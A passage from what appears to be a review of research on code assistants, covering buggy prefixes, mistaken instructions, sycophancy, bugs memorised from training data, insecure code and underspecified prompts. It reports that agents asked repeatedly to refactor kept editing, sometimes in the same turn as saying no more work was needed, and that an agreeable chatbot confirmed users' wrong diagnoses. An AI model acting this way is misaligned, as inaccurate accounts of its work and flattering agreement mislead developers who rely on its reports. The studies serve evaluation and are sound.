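In their example, the function receives a list of deposits and withdrawals for an account that starts at zero, and should return `True` if the balance ever falls below zero. The original code adds each amount to the balance. The altered version subtracts it:

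```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

The normal continuation returns `True` if `balance < 0`, and returns `False` after the loop. With the altered line, a deposit of 1 takes `balance` to −1, so the function returns `True` for [1, 2], a list with no withdrawals. The continuation could give the right answers by checking `balance > 0` instead, because the variable now holds the negative of the real balance, though its name would be misleading. CodeGen-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, changed its continuation in response to the altered line, but the result still failed on [1, 2].

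Dinh and colleagues built two sets of such problems. For buggy-HumanEval, they replaced operators in HumanEval solutions with their opposites, kept the changes that made a test fail, and cut the code off somewhere after the change. This produced 1,896 unfinished functions with one error each. For buggy-FixEval, they found people whose program was rejected in a coding contest and who then submitted one that was accepted. They used the first half of the rejected program if it differed from the first half of the accepted one by at most 20 characters. These errors are less uniform, and a program may contain several.

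CodeGen-2B's pass@1 was 54.9% when it continued the original HumanEval code, but only 3.1% when one operator in that code was changed. It scored 9.3% with just the description and the function's header, so the flawed code was worse than no code. Its scores on the contest problems followed the same order, with 37.8% for the original code, 8.6% without the partial solution and 4.3% for the flawed code. Scores fell just as steeply for three other models in the main comparison, which had between 350 million and 6 billion parameters.

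Much of this drop occurs because the researchers kept only errors that break the reference continuation, so a model that continues the code in the usual way will nearly always fail. The figures measure how rarely these models adapted when an error mattered, not how often a developer's mistake ruins a completion in everyday work.

The researchers also inspected CodeGen-2B's failures by hand. In 90% of the instances, the model's usual continuations were the same as before the change. Most of these failures are explained by insensitivity to a small change, as CodeGen-2B mostly wrote the code it would have written anyway, after a line that made it wrong. In the Codex experiment, by contrast, imitation led the model to write worse code when there were errors nearby. CodeGen-2B did somewhat better when the error was on or near the last line before the cursor.

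### Three repairs, and an interface that can only add

Dinh and colleagues tried three ways of dealing with a buggy prefix without retraining the completion model. The simplest was to delete the partial code and start again from the description. Another was to complete the code as usual and then pass the whole program to RealiT, a model trained to fix bugs.

The remaining method looked for the suspicious line before completing the code. It scored each token by subtracting that token's probability from the probability of the most likely token in the same position. If a model gives `+=` a probability of 0.95 and the developer's `-=` 0.03, the score is 0.92. Another model, InCoder-6B, then rewrote the line with the highest score, and completion continued from the new version.

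The table gives CodeGen-2B's pass@1 for each method, with and without an error in the partial code.

| Method | HumanEval, with error | HumanEval, no error | Contest, with error | Contest, no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the code as it is | 3.1% | 54.9% | 4.3% | 37.8% |
| Delete it and start again | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Complete, then repair | 23.6% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| Rewrite the suspicious line, then complete | 24.9% | 49.6% | 7.2% | 37.0% |

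Every method helped when the partial code contained an error and did harm when it didn't, so the value of a repair depends on how often such errors occur. By these figures, the benefit of rewriting the suspicious line outweighs the harm if more than about 20% of HumanEval requests, or 22% of contest requests, contain an error of the kind tested. For repairing the finished program, the thresholds are 57% and 98%, and for deleting the partial code, they are just under 90% in both cases. Dinh and colleagues note that bugs are infrequent in finished code but may be more common in work in progress.

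RealiT's results on HumanEval also overstate its ability. It was designed for wrong operators and misused variables, and each of those problems contains a wrong operator. It achieved almost nothing on the contest errors.

The interface causes some of the failure, because an inline completion can only add text and so has to make up for the error instead of correcting it. Continuations that do this often exist, and the models occasionally found one. In one problem where `==` had replaced `!=`, the model wrote a correct function by using a `continue` statement to skip the affected cases. But a competent colleague looking at `below_zero` would point out the mistaken minus sign.

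The repairs show roughly how much a model gains from being allowed to edit existing code. On HumanEval, the error lowered CodeGen-2B's score by 51.8 points, and rewriting the suspicious line recovered 21.8, or about two-fifths. On the contest problems, it recovered only 2.9 of 33.5 points, less than a tenth. The rewriting model was three times the size of CodeGen-2B, so not all of the recovery comes from being allowed to edit. The remaining loss comes from failing to find the error or fix it properly, which a better interface would not solve.

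Dinh and colleagues conclude that an editor should treat draft code as a hint about what the developer wants and should propose a change where the draft looks wrong. Next-edit suggestions can now propose such changes in principle, if the model detects the error.

Newer evidence on flawed code is less direct. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on adapting existing code to a new setting, where the code may refer to the wrong names or dependencies, or do something slightly different from what the new project needs. GPT-4o solved 69% of the tasks when the code had no such bugs and 53% when it did. DeepSeek-V3 went from 71% to 53%. Both did worst when the bugs were in what the code does, and GPT-4o's score on those tasks fell from 53% to 34%. Adapting code means changing it, so an interface that can only add text doesn't explain these losses.

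The losses are far smaller than those in the 2023 study, but the two tests are too different to show that models have improved. The newer test also doesn't settle whether the 2021 pattern persists, because it concerns faults in the code that the model has to adapt, whereas Chen and colleagues placed faults in neighbouring functions and compared models of different sizes. Repeating their experiment on models from 2025 and 2026 would take little work, because they published the prompts. Until someone reports such a comparison, it is unclear whether a current assistant writes worse code in a bad file than in a good one, and whether the gap is still wider for larger models.

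A correct prefix doesn't guarantee a correct completion, because a model can also reproduce bugs it memorised in training, as *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found with GPT-3.5.

### Mistaken instructions

An explicit instruction is much better evidence of intent than a stray minus sign, so an assistant should usually follow it. Doing so is a problem when the instruction is based on a mistake or would defeat the developer's purpose.

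*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 30 long tasks. A language model played the user, with personas ranging from a non-programmer to a software architect. One task involved `week_day`, a lookup in the Python web framework Django that numbers the days of the week starting with Sunday as 1. The simulated developer found this inconvenient and told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to make Monday 1 instead.

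The agent noted that the code for all four supported databases counted from Sunday, and changed it. In the next message the developer took back the instruction, because the change would break everything that relied on the old numbering, and asked for a separate lookup instead. DeepSeek restored the original and wrote the new lookup, but left it out of the framework's public interface, so tests that needed it could not load.

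Claude Opus 5 did better on the same task. When the simulated developer said that `week_day` already counted from Monday, Claude replied that it counted from Sunday, built the new lookup separately and left the old one unchanged.

Deng and colleagues present the two sessions as a contrast, but the agents received different messages. Claude had to correct a false statement that it could check against the code. DeepSeek was given a direct order, and the developer might have known that nothing important used the old numbering. DeepSeek was not obviously wrong to carry out the order, but failing to mention that other code might depend on the old behaviour was more clearly an error, since a warning would have taken one sentence.

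In another session, the user's instruction would not have achieved their goal, which was to make the date labels on a chart readable. The user said the labels looked cramped and, guessing at a fix, asked for larger text. Claude Opus 5 rendered the labels and found that the spaces between the words had disappeared, so larger text would have been just as cramped. It explained this before editing anything, and the user dropped the request.

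These are single cases, and the benchmark doesn't measure this kind of error separately. Deng and colleagues report how often an agent settled on the wrong part of the code, whether because it followed a wrong instruction, chased a symptom when the user had given no direction, or rejected a correct hint. The rate was 29% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 31% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 62% for the weakest model. Averaged over all models, it was 72% with a non-coder as the user and 23% with a software architect. The architect also gave more technical detail, so mistaken instructions account for an unknown part of that difference.

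The third of those failures matters for any remedy because an assistant that more readily treats instructions as mistaken will sometimes override a developer who was right.

### Requests that no longer have a point

A harmless request can also become pointless when it is repeated. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to refactor code (improve its structure without changing what it does). They used 50 short, clean Java programs and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without naming a target or a reason. Five models, running in Codex or Claude Code, each worked on all 60 codebases, for a total of 3,000 turns.

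The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of those turns (15%). Complexity and other standard measures of quality improved mainly in the first turn and then levelled off, while the number of links between parts of the code kept rising. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average, while the three GPT models mostly kept editing until about the tenth turn.

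Before that first pause, the models had changed between 8 and 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. These figures make the changes seem larger than they were, because some of the programs had only 13 lines and the count includes every line that an agent changed and later changed back. For the student projects, which had 1,400 to 2,100 lines, the figure was between 0.5 and 0.9. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the short programs, but it resumed when the requests continued and changed a further 6.7 times the programs' length.

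Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn in which they said it needed no more work. For Opus 4.8 on the student projects, this happened in 72% of the turns that contained such a statement. These rates are unreliable. The researchers found the statements with a keyword detector, and measured its precision as the share of flagged turns in which the code stayed unchanged. By their figures, the agent had edited the code in about 170 of roughly 600 flagged turns. They counted those 170 turns both as errors by the detector and as contradictions by the agents. An agent might also make a useful edit and then report that nothing further needs doing, which is not a contradiction.

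The extra edits may not have been failures, since the researchers describe their simulated user as semi-adversarial, and someone who asks ten times for more changes may really want them. It is harder to defend the agent's failure to say that the work was already good enough. In nearly 2,400 turns, it edited the code without saying so, as far as the detector could find. A developer who cannot judge the code would have had no cue to stop asking. More reasoning did not remove the behaviour when Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at five levels of effort. Simulated experts who gave specific directions got more editing.

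### When the assistant agrees with a wrong diagnosis

Chen and colleagues proposed training on human approval as one remedy for Codex's imitation of bugs. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophancy harms people who are debugging.

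Researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each participant received two programs that trained a predictive model badly, with four planted errors in each, and had 10 to 15 minutes per program to improve the result. One program produced a model that fitted its training data too closely. A participant who mistook this for the opposite problem and asked how to fix it would make the model worse by following a helpful-sounding answer.

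Participants used two chatbots based on GPT-4.1, one for each program. A separate model with access to the list of planted errors identified any misconception in the participant's question and passed it to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to support the participant's beliefs. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconception.

Bo and colleagues scored the results on a scale from 0% (the program as supplied) to 100% (fully repaired). Participants averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Individual results varied widely, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). In a quiz about the task, participants who had used the agreeable chatbot were more confident in wrong beliefs, or less confident in right ones, although the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly.

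The experiment exaggerates the difference a developer would see in practice between an agreeable chatbot and a corrective one. The researchers designed one chatbot to agree with participants and encouraged participants to work from their own hypotheses, which gave it more mistakes to agree with. The corrective chatbot had indirect help from an answer key, which ordinary assistants don't have. The result is good evidence that agreeing with a wrong diagnosis can eliminate an assistant's benefit, but it doesn't measure how often assistants do this.

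Developers may also fail to report the problem because they don't notice it. Of the participants, 71% noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated both about equally for helpfulness and reliability. Such ratings would not have helped a company choose the chatbot that worked.

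## Errors learned from public code

An assistant can write a known bug even when the developer's own code contains none. In an example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, a Java program needs an iterator for each of two paths, `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer created `iterator2` from `p1` by mistake and later corrected it to `p2`. GPT-3.5 received only the code above that line and made the same mistake.

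GPT-3.5 may have learned the mistake from a copy of the old code. Or it may have made the mistake for the same reason as the programmer, if the preceding code made `p1` the obvious thing to write. Cleaning the training data would help only in the first case.

### Why fixed bugs stay in public code

When a programmer fixes a bug in a file, copies of that file in other projects still contain the bug until somebody updates them. A training set collected from many repositories can therefore contain the faulty version, the corrected one, or both.

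In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how many files are outdated in The Stack v2, a public collection of 583 million files for training code models. They looked up the files in a record of nearly all public repositories and estimated that 17% have a newer version. About 17% of those outdated files had a bug that was fixed in a newer version, which is 3% of the collection, or some 17 million files. A smaller, cleaned edition still contained 19,944 files whose newer versions fix a publicly listed security flaw.

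Jahanshahi and Mockus identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "error" in the programmer's note on the change. Of the 20 such changes they checked, 3 were not clearly bug fixes. They didn't train a model, so their figures show only which faults a model could learn.

### Known bugs against known fixes

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether models reproduce such bugs, using 16,899 that programmers had fixed in Java projects by changing a single statement. For each bug, they gave the model the code above the faulty statement and compared its completion with the bug and the fix. They excluded cases in which the programmer had changed other code at the same time, since that code could have revealed the bug or the fix.

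Davinci, the larger of two Codex models, wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, or 1.96 bugs for every fix. Across nine models, this ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.10. The ratio fell as model size increased in all three model families, whereas the harm from buggy examples in the 2021 Codex experiment grew with model size.

In the other 60% of cases, Davinci's code matched neither version exactly. Some of these completions could still have been equivalent to one of the versions, so the researchers inspected 401 by hand. About 5% were equivalent to the fix, 3% to the bug, and 90% were wrong in some other way. If those shares hold for all the unmatched completions, the ratio drops to about 1.75.

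The ratio applies only to places where a programmer had made a mistake, so it does not mean that Codex writes more bugs than programmers do. Programmers had written the bug in all 16,899 places, and Davinci wrote the known fix in 13% of them. Jesse and colleagues cite an estimate of one bug of this kind per 1,600 lines.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* added a comparison with ordinary code. The researchers took 546 lines that programmers had later corrected, from the widely used Defects4J benchmark, and 546 ordinary lines of the same kinds, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly for 12.27% of the bug-prone lines and 29.85% of the ordinary ones.

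Much of this gap arises because each bug-prone line has two human-written versions, one faulty and one fixed, and only the fixed version counts as correct. GPT-4 reproduced the faulty version in another 10.81% of cases, so it matched one of the two versions 23% of the time, much closer to its result on ordinary lines.

The researchers also report that 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones, but their table gives 39.8% (415 of 1,043 buggy lines). They counted a line as buggy if its text was closer to the old bug than to the fix, and didn't run the code. The share of identical bugs ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

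A second test used bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. Of the 567 buggy lines GPT-4o wrote, only 117 (21%) were exact copies of the original bugs. It wrote the exact fix 212 times, nearly twice as often, whereas on Defects4J the two counts were almost equal, at 151 and 152. This suggests that GPT-4o had memorised parts of Defects4J, the older benchmark, but the two collections contain different programs, which may explain some of the change.

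### Checking what was in the training data

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2 for the same 16,899 bugs and their fixes. They then tested five models trained on this collection, including JetBrains' Mellum, with 3 to 15 billion parameters each.

The Stack v2 takes up 68 terabytes, so the researchers searched a compact index called a Bloom filter. The index divides each training file into blocks of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stores a numerical fingerprint of each block. Any stretch of 99 characters from a file must include one complete block (50 + 50 − 1 = 99). They therefore added surrounding code to shorter statements to reach 99 characters, then checked whether the fingerprint of any 50-character piece matched a stored one. The index wrongly reports a match about once in a thousand lookups.

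This method can misclassify a pair. A bug and its fix often differ by a single word, and if the matching block covers only the code they share, both seem to be present. The method can also miss a copy with a small change nearby, such as a renamed variable, so "neither detected" doesn't mean that the model never saw similar code.

The researchers generated five completions for each pair. They also used seven measures to compare the probabilities that each model gave to the tokens of the two versions. The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B, an open code model, as how often the fix scored better on two of these measures.

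| Found in the training data | Pairs | Fix favoured by lowest token probability | Fix favoured by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 (67%) | 76% | 57% |
| Only the fix | 2,335 (14%) | 68% | 62% |
| Both versions | 2,169 (13%) | 73% | 51% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 (7%) | 78% | 44% |

The models wrote more bugs than fixes in all four groups. They wrote the bug most often when only the bug was in the training data, and least often when neither the bug nor the fix was. Having only the fix in the training data made the StarCoder2 models write the fix slightly more often, but made little or no difference to SmolLM3.

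### Why the measures and the generated code disagree

The lowest token probability is higher for the fix than for the bug in every group, yet the models mostly write the bug. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that the fix is better, but that the way they choose tokens can still produce the bug.

A simpler explanation is that how often a model generates a line depends mainly on the product of the line's token probabilities, which is not one of the seven measures. Suppose the three tokens of a bug have probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and the four tokens of the fix have 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The fix has the higher lowest probability (0.4 to 0.3) and the higher geometric mean (0.63 to 0.62), which adjusts the product for length. But the product is 0.243 for the bug and 0.162 for the fix, so the model would write the bug one and a half times as often. Each extra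 token reduces the product, and the fixes in this collection tend to be longer than the bugs.

The lowest probability also seems to leave many pairs undecided. The bug and the fix tie if the least likely token comes before the point where they diverge. For bugs where the programmer had used the wrong number and only the fix was in the training data, Mellum's lowest probability favoured the fix in 27 pairs and the bug in 8. The geometric mean favoured the fix in 87 and the bug in 31. The lowest probability apparently decided only 35 of these 118 pairs, so its preference for the fix is weak evidence about the other 83.

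The geometric mean better reflects how the models generate code, and it does shift with the training data. It favoured the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix was present and in 44% when only the bug was. The shift was larger for wrong numbers, where Mellum favoured the fix 87 to 31 when only the fix was present and the bug 102 to 56 when only the bug was. A likely reason is that the code above a line seldom shows what a number should be. For wrong operators, the models favoured the fix whichever version was in the training data.

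### Does the training data cause the bugs?

Training on a bug probably makes a model somewhat more likely to write it, but this can't be the whole explanation. For 67% of the bug-fix pairs, neither version was detected in the training data, and the models still wrote more bugs than fixes. The training data contained only the fix twice as often as only the bug, so a model that copied whichever version was in its training data would have favoured the fix overall.

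The pattern comes partly from how researchers chose the lines. They collected lines where a programmer had written a bug after the same code that the model is given. Whatever misled the programmer can also mislead a model trained to predict what programmers write, even if the model has never seen that bug.

The four groups differ in more than exposure. Bugs that were in the training data without their fixes had survived for 14,152 commits on average, compared with 4,735 for bugs where neither the bug nor its fix was detected. A bug that survives longer has more time to spread, but it may also look right to most readers, and a model might write such a bug without having seen it.

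The tests were harder than ordinary editing in one respect, because the models did not receive the code below the line, and that code may show which version is correct. The models in the exposure study were also small by current standards. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference between the 3-billion- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2, but that range is too narrow to predict how the largest models of 2026 behave.

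*Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) provides a better causal test. It trained one copy of a model on a set of Python functions and another on the same set without its low-quality functions. Both copies then attempted the same 551,000 functions. The second wrote significantly fewer low-quality functions (2.16%), and its code was about as likely to work. This is good evidence that poor training code causes some poor output, although it doesn't show that models copy particular bugs.

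### Insecure habits

Security flaws can survive in public code for years because they often have no effect in normal use. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traces one flaw to a short web server program that somebody posted on GitHub in 2010. An attacker can read files outside the public folder by requesting an address that contains `../`, which means "go up one folder". Browsers remove the `../` before sending a request, so developers who tested the program in a browser concluded that it was safe. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others contradicted them.

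The flawed file-server code spread to Stack Overflow and programming courses, and the researchers confirmed the flaw in 1,756 projects by attacking running copies. They then asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Copilot, to write such a server. The chatbots produced vulnerable code in 76 of 80 attempts, and in 56 of 80 when asked for a secure server.

These chatbots are old, and the result doesn't prove that they copied the public code. The insecure version is the most obvious way to meet the request, so a model could produce it without copying.

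Research on this problem began in 2021, when Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot tasks in which serious security flaws were likely. About 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) also describes a test by Asare and colleagues, similar to the single-statement studies. Copilot received code in which programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, and it reproduced the vulnerability more often than the fix.

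*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 short tasks in five programming languages, using prompts that did not mention security, and ran each program against both ordinary tests and an attack. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among OpenAI's models, this share fell by about 20 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but did not fall further with GPT-5.6 Sol.

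Larger tasks give worse results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), six coding agents passed the ordinary tests on 74 to 91% of tasks, but the best agent passed both those and the security tests on only 25%.

Some of the flaws that Santos de Moura and colleagues found look like habits learned from public code. Almost every model wrote users' text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. In tasks that involved checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, but only 4% of the working Python programs were. The Python library does not run unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so the usual Python code, which the models wrote, is safe.

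This explanation fits other flaws less well. In one task, earlier models wrote code that searched for the user's text literally. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a search pattern, so an attacker can enter a pattern designed to use up the computer's resources.

Assistants can also write insecure code because of the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents on web back ends and found that insecure neighbouring code made their output less secure, while secure neighbouring code made it more secure than it was with no neighbouring code. An insecure suggestion in a real project may therefore come from the training data, the surrounding code or both.

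### Cleaning the data and training further

An obvious remedy is to remove faulty code before training. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia, 2025) describes two models, one trained on a full set of Python functions and the other only on functions in which an automatic analyser found no vulnerability. It concludes that secure training data matters, but that models and their evaluation also need to improve.

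Filtering can remove only the faults that the analyser detects. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a comparison in which an analyser found the expected flaw in 18% of Copilot's programs, while people reading the code found it in 74%. Jesse and colleagues report that such tools also fail to detect single-statement bugs. Such a filter would miss most of the bugs described in this section.

Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing outdated files with their newer versions. This would remove bugs that no analyser detects, provided somebody has already fixed them. Deleting the old version would also be important, because the StarCoder2 models wrote the bug about as often when the training data contained both versions as when it contained only the buggy one. Selecting popular projects is easier, but Jahanshahi and Mockus cite evidence that it doesn't work.

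Labelling code by quality is an alternative to deleting faulty code. A model could learn from all the labelled code and then be given the "high quality" label whenever it writes. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest at least flagging risky files, but didn't test whether this improves a model's output. Labelling also depends on finding the faults first, so it misses the same faults as filtering.

Further training has had mixed results. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* describes a separate model trained on 103,585 bug fixes to choose the best of several completions. Among its choices that resembled either the buggy or the fixed code, about 47% were closer to the fix, compared with 51% for a simple vote among the candidates. OpenAI's models made large gains in security between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but this improvement doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

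Asking for secure code does not reliably produce it. In *SecureForge* (2026), more than 13% of the code from frontier models was still vulnerable after the researchers asked for secure code and supplied the analyser's guidelines. Refining the instructions with an automatic search reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48% without making the code less likely to pass its tests.

Jesse and colleagues added a one-sentence comment to the prompt explaining what the next line was for, which another model had written from the corrected line. Davinci's ratio of known bugs to known fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03 because it wrote more than twice as many fixes. It also wrote 20% more of the known bugs, since its code matched either the faulty or the corrected line more often. When the comment was based on the faulty line, Davinci's ratio still fell, to about 1.56, but the ratios of all seven non-Codex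 models rose.

The comments based on corrected lines had an unfair advantage, because the model that wrote them had access to the correct code. A developer would have to write an equally accurate comment before seeing the mistake, without knowing which line needed one.

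## Why a developer's intent is hard to put into a prompt

Even a careful description of a program often fits several programs that behave differently.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which can be read in more than one way. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps one copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. Someone cleaning up a mailing list wants the first result, while someone looking for invoice numbers that appear only once wants the second.

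A typical assistant writes `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. The code is short, runs without errors and does what many people would expect, so a developer who wanted repeated numbers removed entirely, leaving [1, 3, 4], may not notice the problem. Lahiri calls the difference between what the user means and what the program does the intent gap. A human colleague would use knowledge of the project or ask, while a model relies on statistical patterns in its training data.

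### The limit on guessing

Suppose that 90% of developers who write "remove duplicates" want one copy of each number, and 10% want the repeated numbers gone. If the request is all there is to go on, the best policy is to write the first program every time. In general, let p(r) be the probability that the developer meant reading r, given the request and the rest of the context. The chance that a single program matches the developer's intent then has an upper limit:

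P(match) ≤ the largest p(r)

A weak model may fall short of this limit because it picks the rarer reading or makes a mistake in the code. A more capable model can reach the limit but can't exceed it, and the 10% of developers who wanted the rarer reading then get the wrong program every time. Raising the limit requires more information about the developer's aims, such as the code that will use the result, the answer to a clarifying question, or a postcondition.

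Most requests leave several choices open, and the uncertainty multiplies. In an invented example, a developer asks an assistant to remove duplicates from a list of email addresses. The assistant has to guess whether to keep one copy of a repeated address (and is right with probability 0.8), whether to preserve the original order (0.7), and whether to treat capital and small letters as the same (0.6). If the guesses are independent, the chance of matching the developer on all three is

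0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%

Although each guess is more likely to be right than wrong, the finished program probably differs from what the developer wanted. If the assistant guessed each choice correctly 90% of the time, the chance of the program matching what the developer wanted would rise to 73%.

The calculation underestimates the chance of an acceptable program for two reasons. Choices in real projects are often correlated, so evidence about one can help predict the others. Developers are also indifferent to many of the choices they leave open. If the order of the addresses doesn't matter to the developer, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

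### What a request leaves out

A prompt can fail to convey a developer's intent because its words are ambiguous, it leaves out a requirement, the project follows conventions that nobody wrote down, or the developer doesn't yet know what the program should do. Better wording fixes ambiguity, but it can't convey a decision the developer hasn't made.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of ambiguous wording. One is a request for the strings in a list that contain a given "pattern". The pattern could be exact text or a regular expression, a search notation in which a full stop stands for any character. As a regular expression, "3.5" also matches "345". Treating the pattern as a regular expression can also be insecure, as it was in one of the tasks set by Santos de Moura and colleagues. Grammar can be ambiguous too. In "Sort the list and return the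 unique elements in it", "it" could be the sorted list or the original one. Writers can easily miss such ambiguities in their own writing because they already know which meaning they intend.

Omitted requirements are harder to spot because no word in the prompt points to them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions.

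None of these tasks involved writing code, but programs are full of conditional requirements, such as what to do with an empty list or a missing value. The successful guesses also help explain why developers leave so much out. When the model guesses correctly, developers don't discover that the prompt left out a requirement. A new version of the model may behave differently. Across updates to two model families, 5.9% of unstated requirements were met less often by a margin of more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones.

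Project conventions apply to many tasks at once, so developers rarely think to repeat them. For example, the online shop might store every price as a whole number of cents. A developer asks for a function that takes 10% off a price, and the assistant writes one that returns 899.1 for an item that costs 999 cents. The request doesn't rule this out, but every other function in the project expects a whole number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that conversations about code depend heavily on such unstated expectations about style, architecture and implementation. They describe a "clarification spiral" in which an agent starts work without inferring these constraints, the user rejects the result and adds instructions, and new misunderstandings follow. As a position paper, it doesn't measure how often this happens.

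Unlike most requirements left out of a prompt, a convention often leaves traces in the code, so an assistant with the right files can infer it. But the traces may conflict. If half the shop's functions use cents and half use dollars, the code doesn't show which practice the team is trying to abandon.

### Intent that forms along the way

Sometimes the developer could not have written a complete request at the start, because seeing a working version often raises new questions or shows that the original idea was poor.

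The best large-scale evidence comes from *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 11,579 chat sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The sessions contain 74,998 messages from 899 developers, who had saved their chat histories in public repositories as part of ordinary work. The researchers defined 20 types of message and used GPT-5 mini to label all the messages. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of 400 (an F1 score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

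Developers asked for something that did not yet exist in only 5.9% of messages. They asked for changes to existing or unfinished code in 24.8%, and in 7.2% they redirected the assistant after it had produced working code that did not do what they intended. A message could have more than one label. Tang and colleagues call this way of working "progressive specification", because developers state their requirements over many turns instead of all at the start.

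Some follow-up messages show a change of mind, such as "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" Others respond to a change in the project. For example, one developer had added a field to the server and wanted the web page updated to match. Still others repeat a requirement the assistant failed to meet. "Nope, still gray" is probably an example, although the message alone doesn't show whether the developer had named a colour before.

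These percentages make developers seem to specify less in advance than they do. One detailed request followed by four small adjustments counts as one new implementation and four modifications. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters, compared with 499 for later ones, and 15.9% of opening messages asked for something new, compared with 4.0% of later ones. More than half of the sessions had three messages or fewer. Much of the work was also in existing projects, where a request to change code may be well defined.

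The study is therefore good evidence that developers keep adding and changing requirements as they work, but it doesn't show how many of those requirements they already had in mind. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts with personal projects. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and a team with written plans might behave differently.

Changing goals also make success harder to measure. Wang and colleagues propose scoring an agent by how similar the specification it infers from the request is to the one the user intends. This works only if the user has a specification in mind when writing the request. A developer who decides between two designs after seeing one of them had no definite specification for the agent to infer at the start.

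### Choosing the level of detail

Even a developer with a settled goal has to find words that work. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, studied this problem, known as abstraction matching, among people who used Codex to analyse spreadsheets. It means finding the level of detail and the wording at which a request reliably produces the intended code. One of their users wants to extract the year from a column of dates. The first request below is theirs, and the other two are invented:

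- "Create a new column with the year."
- "Add a column called Year that contains the year from the Launch date column."
- "For each row, split the launch date at the slashes, take the third part, convert it to a whole number, and store it in a new column called Year."

The first request may fail if the table has two columns of dates. The second makes clear which column to use but leaves the method to the model. The third also specifies the method, so it goes wrong on any date written as 2009-05-11. Because the user wanted the year from every date, the third request expresses the intent less accurately than the second, even though it is more detailed.

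Older systems accepted only a narrow range of commands and rejected the rest, so users at least knew to try again. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model will interpret almost any wording, often in a way the user can't see or generalise from. They tested a design called grounded abstraction matching, which translates the generated code back into an editable request.

Adding detail to a prompt moves the work of programming into it. To rule out every unwanted program, a developer has to decide what should happen with an empty list, a tie or a missing value, which are the same decisions a programmer makes when writing the code. English is also a poor notation for recording these decisions, since no compiler reports that a sentence is ambiguous or contradicts an earlier one.

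Prompting does remove some of the work of programming. The developer still has to decide what the program should do, but not always how it should do it, and doesn't need to remember the syntax. For example, "Sort these whole numbers from smallest to largest" determines the result for every list without describing a sorting method. Prompting removes less work when the developer has to spell out the steps.

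Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, measured how the amount of detail in a prompt affects a model's success at coding problems. They had GPT-4.1 write a very detailed description of each problem in two benchmarks, using the reference solution as a guide, and then had another model shorten the descriptions to various maximum lengths. With only the function's header and any necessary imports, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of HumanEval problems. It solved 80% with descriptions of up to 50 words, 86% with up to 100 and 92% with up to 200. With the full descriptions it solved 86%, about ten fewer problems than with the 200-word limit.

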